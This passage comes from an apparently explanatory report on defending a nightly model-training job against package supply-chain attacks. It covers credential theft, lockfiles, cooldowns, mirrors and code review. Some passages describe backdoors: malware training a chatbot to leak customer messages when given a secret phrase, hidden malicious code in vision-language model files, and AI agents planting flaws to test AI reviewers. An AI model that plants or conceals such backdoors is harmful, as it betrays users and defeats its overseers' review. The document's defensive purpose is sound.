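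Two of the stolen Amazon credentials gave different levels of access. The one usable credential in CrowdSec's leaked code could only publish messages to a single topic in a notification service. Someone tried it in August and got no further. The European Commission's key had management rights that could have let the attacker into other Commission accounts, according to Help Net Security's *Trivy supply chain attack enabled European Commission cloud breach* (2026). CERT-EU found no sign that this had happened.

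Even if the nightly job runs with the narrowest role, malware inside it can read that day's conversations and the starting model, and can save a bad new model.

Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use what the malware collects. The attacker in the CrowdSec case used the GitHub token 11 days after the TanStack attack, by which time a credential issued for one job would have expired. Short-lived credentials give less protection while the malware is still running. A six-hour training run needs credentials that last six hours or renew automatically, and malware in the job can use them throughout. According to CloudSEK, the Trivy malware searched the memory of GitHub-hosted runners for short-lived tokens of this kind. Endor Labs reports that the TanStack attacker obtained a legitimate short-lived publishing token and so didn't need a stored one.

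The nightly job could shorten the period further by loading the conversations in the first ten minutes with a read credential that then expires, and by leaving the upload to a separate step that starts after training finishes. The malware would still be able to read the conversations in memory and alter the weights before the upload.

Installing packages in a separate step only partly protects the training job. The company could move line 3 of the job to a machine with no secrets and no customer data, then copy the finished environment to the training machine. This stops a package that attacks while pip is building it. But the `agent-framework` stealer ran whenever Python started. There would have been nothing for it to steal on the installation machine, but it would have been copied to the training machine with the other packages and run again there, where the data is. The main benefit of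 the separate step is that the training machine no longer needs access to PyPI, which makes strict network rules practical.

Those rules list the addresses a job may contact and block all others. For the nightly job, the list could contain only the code repository and the two buckets. The malicious LiteLLM versions of March sent stolen data to a lookalike address, which such a list would have blocked. Kurmi, whose company StepSecurity sells this kind of filter, writes that blocking unauthorised addresses prevents exfiltration in every TeamPCP attack.

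A filter that allows GitHub for cloning could also let malware send out stolen data. SOCRadar reports that when the March malware couldn't send data to its own server, it created a public repository in the victim's GitHub account and uploaded the data there. In the nightly job, a cloning token without permission to create repositories would have stopped that upload, unless the malware found another token. An attacker can also rent a bucket from the company's storage provider, so the filter has to allow only the company's own two buckets, not the provider's whole storage service.

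A job that must read the data can still leak it through its permitted output. Malware could copy conversations into an extra file in the weights bucket, where anyone with read access could collect them. It could also train the chatbot to repeat a customer's message in reply to a secret phrase. The thief would then need access only to the public chatbot, and blocking that route would mean not releasing the model. Rahaman and colleagues demonstrated the same principle on a smaller scale by making language models reveal training settings through coded answers.

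### Revocation after exposure

After an attack, someone has to revoke every credential the malware may have copied, because missing even one can let the attacker back in. At Grafana Labs, malicious code ran on self-hosted runners at 19:21 UTC on 11 May. The company replaced the credentials it knew were affected but missed one. An attacker used it to make a first malicious commit on the morning of 14 May and began copying repositories that afternoon. After confirming the breach on 16 May, the company needed almost 30 hours to suspend or replace every credential the attacker might have accessed. Before teams could resume normal work on a repository, they had to move it to a system that issues short-lived tokens with narrow permissions.

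Revoking credentials one by one is also risky. CloudSEK estimates that one of Trivy's automation tokens remained usable for about 20 days after the first clean-up of the Trivy attack.

The order of clean-up and revocation also matters on the infected machine. Semgrep's *TanStack Router Packages Hit by Mini Shai-Hulud TheBeautifulSandsOfTime Supply Chain Attack* warns that the TanStack malware may keep checking whether a stolen GitHub token still works and destroy data if it has been revoked. Mistral's instructions are to clean the affected systems before replacing their secrets, but a long clean-up gives the thief more time to use the stolen credentials. A team can avoid most of that delay by shutting the machine down and then immediately revoking the credentials.

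After the `agent-framework` attack, the invented company would need to shut down the GPU machine, then revoke the cloning token, the cloud key and any credentials from the machine's role. Its cloud logs might show whether anyone had used these credentials from elsewhere. It should also return to the previous night's model, because the malware could have changed the new one. If the logs showed that someone had copied the conversations, revoking the key would stop further downloads but wouldn't recover the messages already taken.

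## Lockfiles, hashes and delayed upgrades

On 17 November the nightly job would have installed a malicious `agent-framework` because line 3 accepts every version from 1.26.0 upwards. A lockfile would have prevented that. It lists the exact version of every direct and indirect dependency, with a hash for each downloaded file, so a new release reaches the job only after someone updates the list. A cooldown, which makes the installer ignore versions published within the last few days, would also have worked because both malicious versions were gone within an hour.

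### Four ways to write down a dependency

The table shows the package in four forms. The hash is invented and shortened.

| Form | Entry | What an attacker could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Version range | `agent-framework>=1.26.0` | Publish a newer version of this package or of any package it needs |
| Exact pin | `agent-framework==1.26.0` | Publish a newer version of a package it needs, or supply another file as 1.26.0 |
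| `pip freeze` list | `agent-framework==1.26.0`, with a similar line for every other installed package | Supply another file under one of the listed version numbers |
| Lockfile with hashes | `agent-framework==1.26.0 --hash=sha256:3b1f…`, with a similar line for every other package | Change the lockfile, or get malicious code into a version before the team locks it |

On 17 November, the range would have selected 1.26.1, and the other three forms would have selected 1.26.0. The exact pin would have worked only because the attackers had altered `agent-framework` itself, since the pin doesn't cover the package's dependencies.

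The command `pip freeze` prints the exact version of every package in an environment. PyPI warns that this output is not a lockfile, because it contains no hashes. Without a hash, pip accepts any file an index offers under the right version number. PyPI doesn't let publishers overwrite a file, but they can add new files to a version after its release. On a company's own package server, an intruder might be able to replace an existing file.

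### How installers check hashes

A developer can create a lockfile for pip with `pip-compile --generate-hashes`, which works out the full set of packages once and writes it to a file with their hashes. The team commits that file, and line 3 becomes `pip install --require-hashes --only-binary :all: -r requirements.txt`. Pip then downloads each package, computes its hash, and stops the installation if the hash isn't in the lockfile. The `--only-binary :all:` option makes pip refuse source distributions.

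According to pip's *Secure installs*, if the requirements file contains even one hash, pip requires hashes for every package, including indirect dependencies not listed in the file, because a single unhashed package would be enough to let malicious code in. Since version 26.2, a team can turn this rule off with `--no-require-hashes`, for example to combine hashed packages with code from a local folder. pip then checks only the hashes it is given, so a missing hash no longer causes an error.

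PyPI sends its own hash with each download link, but pip doesn't count it towards this requirement because someone who controlled the index could change both the file and the hash. The hash in the team's repository protects against that because it is stored separately from the index.

pip makes an exception for packages that it built from source on the same machine and kept in its cache. In that case, pip compares the lockfile with a stored record of the source archive's hash, not with the hash of the built wheel. A program that can write to the cache could therefore alter the wheel without causing a mismatch. On a self-hosted runner that several jobs share, the safer choice is to disable the cache.

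uv writes its own lockfile, `uv.lock`. Astral, the company that develops uv, describes it as portable across operating systems, processor types and Python versions, so a laptop and a GPU server can use the same file. Commands such as `uv sync` can also modify it. A production job should add `--locked`, which makes uv stop with an error if the lockfile is out of date. Teams that use uv with a requirements file should know that its default is looser than pip's. uv checks hashes that are present and ignores missing ones unless someone passes `--require-hashes`.

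Until recently, each Python tool had its own lockfile format. A shared standard, `pylock.toml`, was approved in April 2025. The Python Packaging User Guide's *pylock.toml Specification* requires at least one hash for every downloaded archive or wheel, and lets the lockfile record each download's size, upload time and address. A package from Git needs a commit identifier instead of a hash. The installer must choose among the listed files without checking the package index, so a newly uploaded file can't replace a locked one.

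Support for the standard is still new. InfoQ (2026) reported that only uv could install from such a file before pip 26.1 came out in April. The release *Announcement* from PyPA, the group that maintains pip, called the feature experimental and warned that it could change substantially or be removed. Pipenv, another installer, uses a `pylock.toml` instead of its own lockfile when a project has both, according to its *PEP 751 pylock.toml Support*.

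Lockfiles are long. When the developer Simon Willison locked two packages with the new pip, he got a 519-line file (Willison, 2026). *The Design Space of Lockfiles Across Package Managers* (2025), which compared seven package managers and interviewed 15 developers, found that developers value lockfiles but often struggle to maintain and interpret them.

### GPU builds, source builds and system libraries

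Machine-learning packages are hard to pin in all these formats. PyTorch publishes several builds of each release, one for CPUs and others for different versions of CUDA, Nvidia's GPU software. A suffix identifies the build, as in `2.12.0+cu126`. The pin `torch==2.12.0` matches any of them, so two machines with the same pin can run different code. A hash distinguishes the builds, but a lockfile made on a laptop may lack the hash of the build that the GPU server needs. The simplest solution is to create the lockfile inside the container image that production uses.

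Many of these builds come from PyTorch's own index. Once a lockfile exists, its hashes stop a dependency-confusion attack like the one on `torchtriton`, because a file from the wrong index won't match. Updating the lockfile brings the risk back, because pip again pools the indexes and takes the highest version, and the locking tool records the attacker's hash. uv lets a project assign a package to one index, which protects updates too.

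Some GPU extensions exist only as source code. For these, a lockfile fixes the source archive but not the compiler or build tools, and the `pylock.toml` standard has no field for build requirements. Some teams restricted their build tools with a constraints file, which lists permitted versions. PyPA's *Announcement* (2026) of pip 26.2 says that ordinary constraints files no longer affect the temporary environments in which pip builds packages. Teams now have to use `--build-constraint` instead, and a team that misses this change when upgrading pip could end up building with the newest tools. It is safer to build the extension once, store the wheel on a private index and lock the wheel's hash.

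Python lockfiles also leave out system libraries, such as those that `apt-get` installs, but a container image's digest covers them. The digest is the hash of the image's manifest, which lists the hash of each layer of files in the image, so changing any file changes the digest. If line 1 of the job used `trainer@sha256:<digest>` instead of `trainer:latest`, the job would get the same system and CUDA libraries every night. Teams that used digests for LiteLLM's images would not have received the malicious ones on 21 October just because the tags moved.

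An image digest doesn't pin the GPU driver, which belongs to the host machine, or anything the job downloads after it starts. Line 3 should therefore run while the team builds the image. The build also needs to pin its inputs, including the base image and system packages.

### The argument for locking

The case for lockfiles has four steps:

1. Attackers who hijack a package usually publish their code as a new version.
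2. A job that installs from a lockfile ignores new versions and rejects altered files.
3. The malicious version can therefore reach the job only if someone updates the lockfile while that version is available.
4. A team can update the lockfile much less often than the job runs, and can test each update before production uses it.

The 2026 attacks on the LiteLLM, Lightning, `mistralai` and `agent-framework` packages support the claim about new versions. The attack on Trivy's GitHub actions doesn't fit it, because the attackers moved existing tags.

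Lockfiles protect less when teams update often. Dependabot, GitHub's bot for dependency updates, opens a pull request when a new version appears. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which 56.2 percent of configured update checks ran daily and outside automation merged 8.17 percent of the bot's pull requests. With daily checks and automatic merging, a team that has a lockfile takes in new releases almost as fast as a team without one.

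### The chance of installing a malicious version

Suppose a job installs the newest package versions every *T* minutes, and a malicious version is available for *w* minutes. If the attack is equally likely to start at any point in the job's cycle, the chance that the job installs the malicious version is *w* / *T* when *w* is less than *T*, and 1 otherwise.

According to PyPI, the LiteLLM attack window in March was 2 hours 32 minutes, or 152 minutes, compared with 1,440 minutes in a day and 10,080 in a week. The table also includes two other attacks, one of them on telnyx, a communications-service package that the same campaign hit in March.

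| How often the job or lockfile takes new versions | `agent-framework` (about 55 minutes) | LiteLLM in March (152 minutes) | telnyx (222 minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every hour | 92% | Certain | Certain |
| Every day | 3.8% | 10.6% | 15.4% |
| Every week | 0.5% | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| At any interval, with a three-day cooldown | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The results are zero because all three malicious releases disappeared within three days. They also depend on every installer applying the cooldown and on the index reporting upload times correctly.

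The other figures assume that each installation or update takes the newest version directly from PyPI, and that nobody can get the file after its removal. In the weekly row, they are the chance that the malicious version enters the lockfile, before any review or test can stop it.

Random timing is the least realistic assumption. The nightly job always starts at 21:00 UTC, so an attack's hours determine whether the job is exposed. It would have missed the March attack on LiteLLM, which ended at about 13:11, but would have run during the one on `agent-framework`. An attacker who wants to reach automated builds can choose an hour when many of them run.

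The table also covers only one attack at a time. Suppose ten independent attacks like the one on LiteLLM (an invented number) compromised packages in the job's dependency tree in a year. With daily installations, the chance of at least one reaching the job would be 1 − (1 − 0.1056)¹⁰, or about 67 percent, compared with 14 percent with weekly updates.

If the weekly update runs while the malicious version is on PyPI, the lockfile records that version and its hash, and every later run requests the same file. Once PyPI removes the file, installation fails, which at least alerts the team. However, the malicious code can steal the job's secrets the first time it runs.

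### The case against pinning

Old versions keep their known flaws. *PyPitfall* found 4,655 packages on PyPI whose version rules allow only releases with known security flaws for at least one dependency, so any successful installation includes a flawed release. Locking a training job's dependencies and never updating them gradually creates the same problem.

The most detailed criticism of pinning comes from He, Vasilescu and Kästner (2025), in *Pinning Is Futile*. They took 10,000 npm packages and 10,000 GitHub projects that use npm, and made a copy of each with every direct dependency pinned to an exact version. They then reconstructed what npm would have installed for the original and the copy at five dates over a year, assuming nobody updated the pins.

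To measure the risk from malicious updates, they counted floating links, meaning every place in the dependency tree where one package accepts a range of versions of another. Pinning barely changed the total:

| Average per project | Version ranges | Direct dependencies pinned |
|---|---|---|
| Floating links | 432.35 | 427.83 |
| Dependencies with known flaws | 2.13 | 2.70 |
| Outdated direct dependencies | 5.96 | 8.78 |

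Most packages in the tree are indirect dependencies, whose version ranges the project's owner doesn't control. In the statistical model that He and colleagues fitted, pinning increases the number of floating links in large trees. It changes the logarithm of that number by about −0.519 + 0.084 × ln(*n*), where *n* is the number of packages in the tree. With pinning, a tree of 50 packages has roughly 17 percent fewer floating links, and a tree of 2,000 has roughly 13 percent more. The researchers put the crossover at 498 packages, a size that 26 percent of the GitHub projects reached.

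The reversal occurs because npm, unusually, can install several versions of the same package. If a project pins version 1.2 of a package and one of its dependencies needs 1.3 or later, npm installs both, and each can bring in further packages with their own version ranges. pip allows only one version of a package in an environment. Outside npm, He and colleagues therefore expect pinning direct dependencies to reduce the risk slightly but cause more version conflicts.

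Despite its title, the study supports lockfiles for a job like the nightly one. It recommends that applications lock their entire dependency tree, and argues against pinning only the direct dependencies. It found that 44.21 percent of the GitHub projects had committed an npm lockfile. Its measure counts opportunities for an attack, and gives a link to an obscure package the same weight as a link to LiteLLM.

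They also simulated what would happen if the maintainers of 100 well-chosen packages pinned their dependencies and reviewed every update. This reduced the average spread of an attack by about 30 percent, and by about 76 percent if npm let packages pass their whole locked dependency tree on to users. These results are optimistic, because the simulated reviewers catch every malicious update and approve every good one without delay.

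Delaying upgrades leaves more known flaws in place, but the increase is smaller than it may seem. The average number of known flaws rose from 2.13 to 2.70 in projects that did no maintenance for up to a year, and a team that updates every week would fall behind much less. Many flaws are also hard to exploit, whereas malicious code acts as soon as it runs. The nightly job accepts no connections from the internet, so a flaw in an unused web server matters little there. A flaw in the code that parses customers' messages matters more, because a customer could write a message that exploits it.

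### Cooldowns and their settings

A cooldown lets a team keep taking new versions, but only after a delay. Renovate, another update bot, introduced a delay in 2019, before the recent attacks, because npm publishers could withdraw a new release within 72 hours and break other people's builds. In November 2025 the developer William Woodruff argued for cooldowns as a defence against hijacked packages, and Willison (2025) quotes his view that they are "empirically effective". Most major installers added a cooldown setting over the following months.

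In uv, the line `exclude-newer = "P3D"` in a project's settings excludes versions less than three days old. The equivalent for pip is `uploaded-prior-to = P3D` in its configuration file. According to Willison (2026), uv added support for relative periods, such as three days, in version 0.9.17 in December 2025. pip 26.0, released in January 2026, accepted only a fixed date, and version 26.1 added relative periods in April.

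The cooldown applies when a tool chooses package versions, so for a locked job it matters most when the lockfile is updated. Since version 26.2, pip also applies the cooldown when it installs from a `pylock.toml` file, which can catch releases that are too new in a lockfile created without a cooldown.

Apache Airflow, a widely used program for scheduling data pipelines, adopted a four-day cooldown on 27 March 2026, three days after the first LiteLLM attack. *Add 4-day cooldown for uv dependency resolution* (Potiuk, 2026) also had to lower the minimum version of one dependency, because the previously required version was less than four days old.

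According to its documentation, uv treats a file without an upload time as unavailable when it applies a cooldown. The developer gsprochette found that a project's one-week cooldown blocked PyTorch's GPU builds, however old they were, because PyTorch's index didn't provide upload times. The fix was to apply the cooldown only to PyPI. For packages from PyTorch's index, the team has to rely on hashes and on waiting before it updates.

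A cooldown set in one tool doesn't apply to the others. Dependabot's cooldown delays the bot's pull requests, but a colleague who updates the lockfile by hand can still pull in a version published a minute ago. If the invented company put its cooldown in uv's project settings, it wouldn't apply to a notebook cell that runs `!pip install`. Setting cooldowns for both uv and pip in the container image would cover that case, unless the notebook overrode them.

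Few projects had adopted Dependabot's cooldown feature by spring 2026. Tanaka and colleagues examined 1,462 popular GitHub repositories that use Dependabot and found that 135 adopted the cooldown in the ten months after GitHub introduced it. Security was a motive in 83 of the 92 cases where they could determine one. Most adopters kept the settings simple, and 64.3 percent of the general delays were seven days.

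### How quickly malware disappears

Whether a three-day or seven-day cooldown is enough depends on how long malicious releases stay online. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, reconstructed 12 attacks from 2018 to 2026 that used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of existing packages. Ten were on npm and two on PyPI. The 41 malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A strict one-day cooldown would have kept out 36 of them, and a seven-day cooldown would have kept out 40, with no known removal time for the last one. Those 40 were all removed within 2.5 days, so a three-day cooldown would have worked as well as a seven-day one.

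Nesbitt (2026), in *Package Managers Need to Cool Down*, reports a less favourable result from Woodruff, who examined ten attacks and found that eight had exposure windows of less than a week. Both collections contain only publicly reported attacks, so neither would include a hijacked release that has gone unnoticed for a year.

Some malicious packages survive much longer. He and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which malicious packages remained available for 209 days on average. *CHASE* (2026) mentions a package that stole Amazon credentials and stayed on PyPI from March 2021 to November 2024, with 37,100 downloads. Thousands of users and several security companies watch each release of a popular package such as LiteLLM or the JavaScript package axios, while an obscure package may have nobody watching it. Cooldowns therefore work best against hijacks of well-known packages and give little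 protection against an old lookalike.

Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* objects that patient attackers can wait out a cooldown, since malware may look harmless until it reaches the right environment. Sonatype sells an alternative to cooldowns, but its objection is sound. An attacker could write code that stays inactive for two weeks. A cooldown could still help, because scanners can read code that hasn't run, but during that time the code would do none of the visible damage that often exposes malware.

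### Who installs first

In *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, Paterson objects to cooldowns on moral and practical grounds. He argues that a cooldown works because other people install the new version first, suffer the attack and report it. If everyone waited three days, the reports would come three days later.

The usual reply is that most malware is found by scanners rather than by victims. Security companies download and examine new releases without installing them in production, and they would continue even if every user waited to upgrade. According to Heffner, the security company Socket flagged the malicious axios release of March 2026 about six minutes after publication, although the release stayed up for about three hours. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes a scanner that examined 91,949 PyPI packages over 37 days. Each day it found about 2.5 malicious packages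 and raised two false alarms.

Scanners find enough malware to make an upgrade cooldown worthwhile even if everyone adopts one, but some attacks would then be discovered later than they are now. Users raised the alarm about the March attack on LiteLLM, sending PyPI 13 reports. The `mailreader` campaign used packages that look harmless to a scanner that examines each one separately.

Paterson instead proposes an upload queue at the registry. PyPI would accept a new version, show it to scanners and volunteer testers, notify the maintainers, and release it to everyone else a few days later. Debian, a Linux distribution, already makes packages wait 2 to 10 days before they enter its testing version. A queue would protect people who have never heard of cooldowns, and a maintainer would learn of an unauthorised release before users could install it. The queue would also delay every legitimate release,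 so the registry would need staff to decide which urgent fixes could skip the wait. A company can set a cooldown today without waiting for PyPI to add a queue.

### Urgent security fixes

With weekly updates and a three-day cooldown, a fix reaches the nightly job between 3 and 10 days after publication. That is too slow if attackers are already exploiting the flaw. Dependabot and Renovate therefore skip the cooldown by default for security updates, according to PyPI. A team can also set a different period for one package in uv with `exclude-newer-package`, or lift the cooldown for a single pip command with `--uploaded-prior-to=P0D`.

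Lifting the delay for a whole command also lifts it for every indirect dependency that the command installs. A careful team would fetch only the fixed package, with pip's `--no-deps` option, and leave everything else at its locked version. The exemption should also name the exact version. Santos-Grueiro recommends this for exemptions from a related check in pnpm, a JavaScript installer, and gives axios as the reason. A team that exempted the whole axios package would have admitted the attacker's version 0.30.4 along with the maintainers' 0.30.3.

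An exemption is most dangerous during an attack, when people are in a hurry and the replacement may be infected too, as it was at Ultralytics. A team that finds a bad version in its lockfile should normally go back to an older version with a known hash rather than upgrade to one released an hour ago. Upgrading makes sense when the problem is an accidental flaw that all the older versions share.

### Private package mirrors

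A private mirror is a company's own package server that holds copies of PyPI packages. Many mirrors fetch whatever a user requests and keep a copy. This makes installations faster and more reliable, but users can still receive a new malicious version as quickly as they would from PyPI. A mirror improves security only if somebody controls what enters it, for example by admitting only approved versions or only those older than three days.

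If the network blocks direct access to PyPI, a company can enforce its cooldown on new releases at its package mirror. The rule would then cover pip, uv and `!pip install` lines in notebooks, whatever their own settings. The mirror can also serve as a training job's only index and block outside packages that use the names of internal ones, which prevents dependency confusion. It keeps old files too, so a locked job still runs after a publisher deletes a release.

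Keeping old files is also a mirror's main danger. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) reports more than 4,500 malicious packages in major downstream mirrors. Suppose the company's mirror had copied LiteLLM 1.82.8 on the morning of 24 March, and a developer had updated the lockfile an hour later. After PyPI quarantined the release, the mirror would have kept supplying it. The hash would have matched, and the job would have installed the credential stealer every night without an error. Whoever runs the mirror therefore has to delete what PyPI withdraws and search the company's lockfiles and container images for the same version.

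## Code review before a production run

A lockfile helps only if the company controls who can edit it, and currently anyone on the team can push to `nightly`. The usual control is code review before each merge.

### What an approval records

An approval on GitHub records that a specific account accepted a specific diff. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, GitHub saves the diff as it stood at the moment of approval and treats it as the changes the reviewer approved.

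Approval doesn't guarantee that a second person read the change. A colleague can approve without reading, and a thief can approve with a stolen token, as the LiteLLM attacker did. An approved change may also be unsafe, because reviewers miss many flaws, and production may not have run the approved code, because the runner may have fetched a different commit.

A record of code review is useful because one insider or one stolen account can no longer change production code alone. SLSA's *Source*, part of a public framework for supply-chain security, reserves its highest level for branches where two trusted people have agreed to every change.

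### From approval to execution

The company could start by turning on branch protection for `nightly`. GitHub has several optional settings that close gaps in it:

| Setting | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| Dismiss approvals when the diff changes | The author adds malicious code after a colleague has approved |
| Require someone else to approve the latest push | A reviewer pushes a last change that nobody else sees |
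| Require approval from code owners (people named as responsible for certain files) | Someone who doesn't know the training code approves a change to it |
| Accept an automated check's result only from a named app | Anyone with write access marks a failed security scan as passed |
| Apply the rules to administrators | An administrator pushes without review |

OpenSSF's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* recommends the setting in the top row. GitHub's *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023) explains that, until June 2023, even the basic approval rule could fail because approvals of different pull requests could combine, so a pull request that nobody had approved could be merged into a protected branch.

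These settings control what enters the branch. To control what runs, the company also has to connect approvals to the runner:

1. After each merge, a small program outside the training job checks the approvals and adds the full hash of the new commit to a list.
2. At 21:00 UTC the scheduler takes the newest hash from the list and passes it to the job in place of the name `nightly`.
3. The runner downloads that commit, checks that the code matches the hash, and stops if it doesn't.

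The program has to record the hash after the merge, because merging usually creates a commit that didn't exist when the reviewer approved the diff.

A runner that accepts any commit in the history of `nightly` can run malicious code even if every pull request was reviewed. Suppose a pull request has five commits, the third of which adds a credential stealer that the fifth removes. The overall diff is clean, so a colleague approves it, and an ordinary merge puts all five commits into the branch's history. Anyone who can choose which commit the job runs could then pick the third. Restricting the runner to a list of the commits that `nightly` pointed to after each merge prevents this, as does squash merging, which turns each pull request into a single commit.

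Commits made before the company introduced the rule don't belong on the list either. SLSA's claims about a branch's protection likewise apply only from a particular commit onwards.

The main way around these controls is through an administrator's account. By default, GitHub's branch rules don't apply to administrators or to anyone whose role includes permission to bypass the rules. A team can apply the rules to administrators too, but an administrator can still edit the rules, as the LiteLLM attacker did with the owner's token. The company can reduce this risk by keeping the list of approved commits in a cloud account that GitHub administrators don't control, and by having the program accept approvals only from reviewers named there. Someone with only the owner's token would then still need a reviewer's account.

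### How often human reviewers find flaws

Reviewers seldom discuss security. *SeRe* (2026) cites a study in which 1 percent of review comments on Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, concerned security. *SecureReviewer* (2025) cites another in which fewer than 1 percent of 430,000 comments did. These figures don't show how many flaws reviewers overlook, since most changes may contain none. Researchers can measure that in experiments by planting known flaws and counting the ones reviewers miss.

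In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people, most of them software engineers, to review a code change with two flaws. One exposed sensitive information in error messages, and the other hashed passwords with MD5, which has long been known to be weak. Of the 33 participants who received no instructions about security, 1 found the leak and 7 the MD5 flaw. Of the 41 asked to focus on security, 19 found the leak and 25 the MD5 flaw. Giving people a security checklist as well made no significant difference.

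*Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller experiment that is closer to machine learning. Fourteen practitioners, mostly doctoral students, received the files that define two models. Each model came in an original version and a version with hidden malicious code, which made up 1 to 1.5 percent of the file. The participants had 15 minutes to choose the version they preferred. Nobody raised a security concern, and most preferred the malicious version of each model (8 to 6 and 10 to 4). The researchers then warned them that a backdoor might be present and gave them five more minutes. One person found the malicious code, in one of the two models, and several others flagged harmless lines.

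The warning probably helped less here because MD5 is a familiar mistake, whereas the hidden code looked like an ordinary part of a model. The study had too few participants (14) and too little time to establish a reliable detection rate for reviewers in general. However, its participants had an easier task than most reviewers because they received only the relevant files.

### AI reviewers and false alarms

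AI reviewers have improved quickly. *GitHub's Copilot Code Review* (September 2025) reported that GitHub's AI reviewer was ineffective at detecting a wide range of known vulnerabilities. Several studies from 2026 report much better results.

*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on the changes that introduced 265 vulnerabilities into Firefox and eight other projects. *CyberDual* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) had AI agents hide 1,088 working flaws in maintenance work on 14 software libraries, then checked whether each attack still worked after an AI review. *PRWeaver* (Wang, Cheng and Xie, 2026) planted 208 attacks, nearly all in Python projects. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) built a reviewer, PRGuard, and compared it with CodeRabbit, a commercial product. *CT0* (2026)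 tested a security model on standard Java test cases.

| Study | Material | Flaws found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, Firefox and others | 265 accidental flaws | 32.5% to 78.1%, depending on the model | Not measured |
| Yang and colleagues, *CyberDual* | 1,088 planted flaws | 85% to 91% | Not measured |
| Wang and colleagues | 208 planted attacks, each in one pull request | 42% to 79% | Not reported |
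| Chen and colleagues, PRGuard | 63 vulnerable pull requests | 52 or 54, depending on the model | 4 or 5 of 50 |
| Chen and colleagues, CodeRabbit | 31 vulnerable pull requests | 16 | 0 of 6 |
| *CT0* | 251 Java test cases, 120 of them vulnerable | 114 | 19 of 131 |

The tasks differ too much to rank these systems against each other, but the results show why a team should read an AI reviewer's explanation as well as its verdict. CodeRabbit blocked 24 of the 31 vulnerable pull requests but named the actual flaw in only 16. An author could fix the problem it reported, resubmit the change, and leave the real flaw in place. In the tests on Firefox and other projects, 68 percent of the misses were cases where the model reported a problem in the right file but gave the wrong explanation.

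False alarms matter more in daily use than in these tests, because most real changes are harmless. Suppose 5 of every 1,000 changes were malicious (an invented figure) and a reviewer had the error rates reported for *CT0*. The reviewer would catch nearly all 5 but also raise about 144 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 31 would be real. At that rate, people may start dismissing alarms without reading them. The older static-analysis tools, which search code for known patterns, have the same problem. *SeRe* cites a study in which 76 percent of the warnings from a combination of these tools were irrelevant.

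In spring 2026, LiteLLM began requiring an AI scan of every pull request. Dholakia and Jaffer write in *May Townhall Updates* that the company patched 89 vulnerabilities in four weeks, 78 of which the scanner had reported. They also say false positives never block a merge. The scan did not stop the October attacker, who bypassed the branch rules.

Adding a second AI reviewer from another company may help. In *CyberDual*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol caught 69 percent of the attacks that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 missed, though the researchers didn't measure how many harmless changes the pair would reject. Reviewers that wrote their own test inputs also tended to catch more attacks. Running the project's existing tests didn't help, and they usually passed even when the reviewer had missed an attack.

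### Difficult changes

A large refactoring, which reorganises code and isn't meant to change its behaviour, can hide one harmful edit among hundreds of harmless ones. Wang and colleagues tested something similar by showing AI reviewers an attack together with 24 harmless pull requests. The reviewers detected 16 to 22 percent of attacks, compared with 50 to 60 percent when they examined the pull requests one at a time.

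Size alone may not be the cause. Among the real vulnerabilities from Firefox and the other projects, detection had little to do with the size of the change, although the researchers included only changes of up to 2,000 lines. The detection rate fell from about seven in ten when the flaw involved one file to under four in ten when it involved five or more. A team can make refactorings easier to review by putting renamed and moved code in one pull request and changes in behaviour in another. The reviewer can then check the first by running the same renaming tool and comparing the results.

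A lockfile update can also run to thousands of lines, and nobody can tell by reading a hash whether it belongs to the right file. An attacker could change one package's hash and download address among hundreds of legitimate updates. A program should therefore do most of the checking:

1. CI creates the lockfile again from the list of direct dependencies, using the same tool and the same cut-off date for new versions. The job has no secrets, because pip may have to run a publisher's code.
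2. CI rejects the pull request if the new lockfile differs from the proposed one.
3. The reviewer gets a short list of the packages that are new or have changed version, with the age of each release.

A person can judge that list, for example by asking why fine-tuning suddenly needs a package for sending email. A matching lockfile shows only that the proposed versions are the ones the index offers, not that they are harmless, so the team still needs the cooldown.

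A change to a training configuration can be dangerous because it is so short. Suppose a pull request changes the nightly job's data path from `conversations/` to `conversations-clean/`. The change is safe only if no outsider can write to the new folder, even though its name sounds like an improvement. Write permissions are in the cloud provider's settings, which the reviewer doesn't see. AI reviewers have trouble with such cases too. CodeRabbit named the flaw in 16 of 24 cases where the evidence was in the files the pull request touched, but in none of the 7 where it was elsewhere.

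Permissions are a better defence here. If the job's role can read only the approved folder, a redirected path causes an error unless someone also changes the role. Some settings never go through review. If the scheduler supplies the data path as a parameter, someone can point an approved commit at different data without changing any code. The runner should read such settings from the approved commit instead.

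When a colleague approves every change within a minute, those approvals look the same in GitHub's records as one from someone who spent an hour on the change. Requiring more approvals may not help much, since *SeRe* cites an analysis of 3,126 projects in which thorough review was associated with fewer vulnerabilities but the number of reviewers had little effect. Asking reviewers to look for security problems takes little effort and worked well in the experiment by Braz and colleagues, but people may stop noticing the request if it appears on every pull request. A team would probably gain more by requiring fewer reviews and giving each to a named code owner with time to do it.

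### Code written by agents

Coding agents make code changes easy to produce, but someone still has to review them. According to GitHub figures cited by Chen and colleagues, monthly commits rose from 1.4 billion in April 2026 to 2.9 billion in August, while merged pull requests approached 130 million a month. These totals include work by both people and agents, so they indicate the load on reviewers but not the share of code that agents write.

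*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 percent more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. It also cites evidence that many AI-generated pull requests receive no review. The 239 practitioners in the paper's own survey wanted such pull requests to have a limited scope, testing beyond CI, and a person who would take responsibility for the code after the merge, but they didn't reject them on principle.

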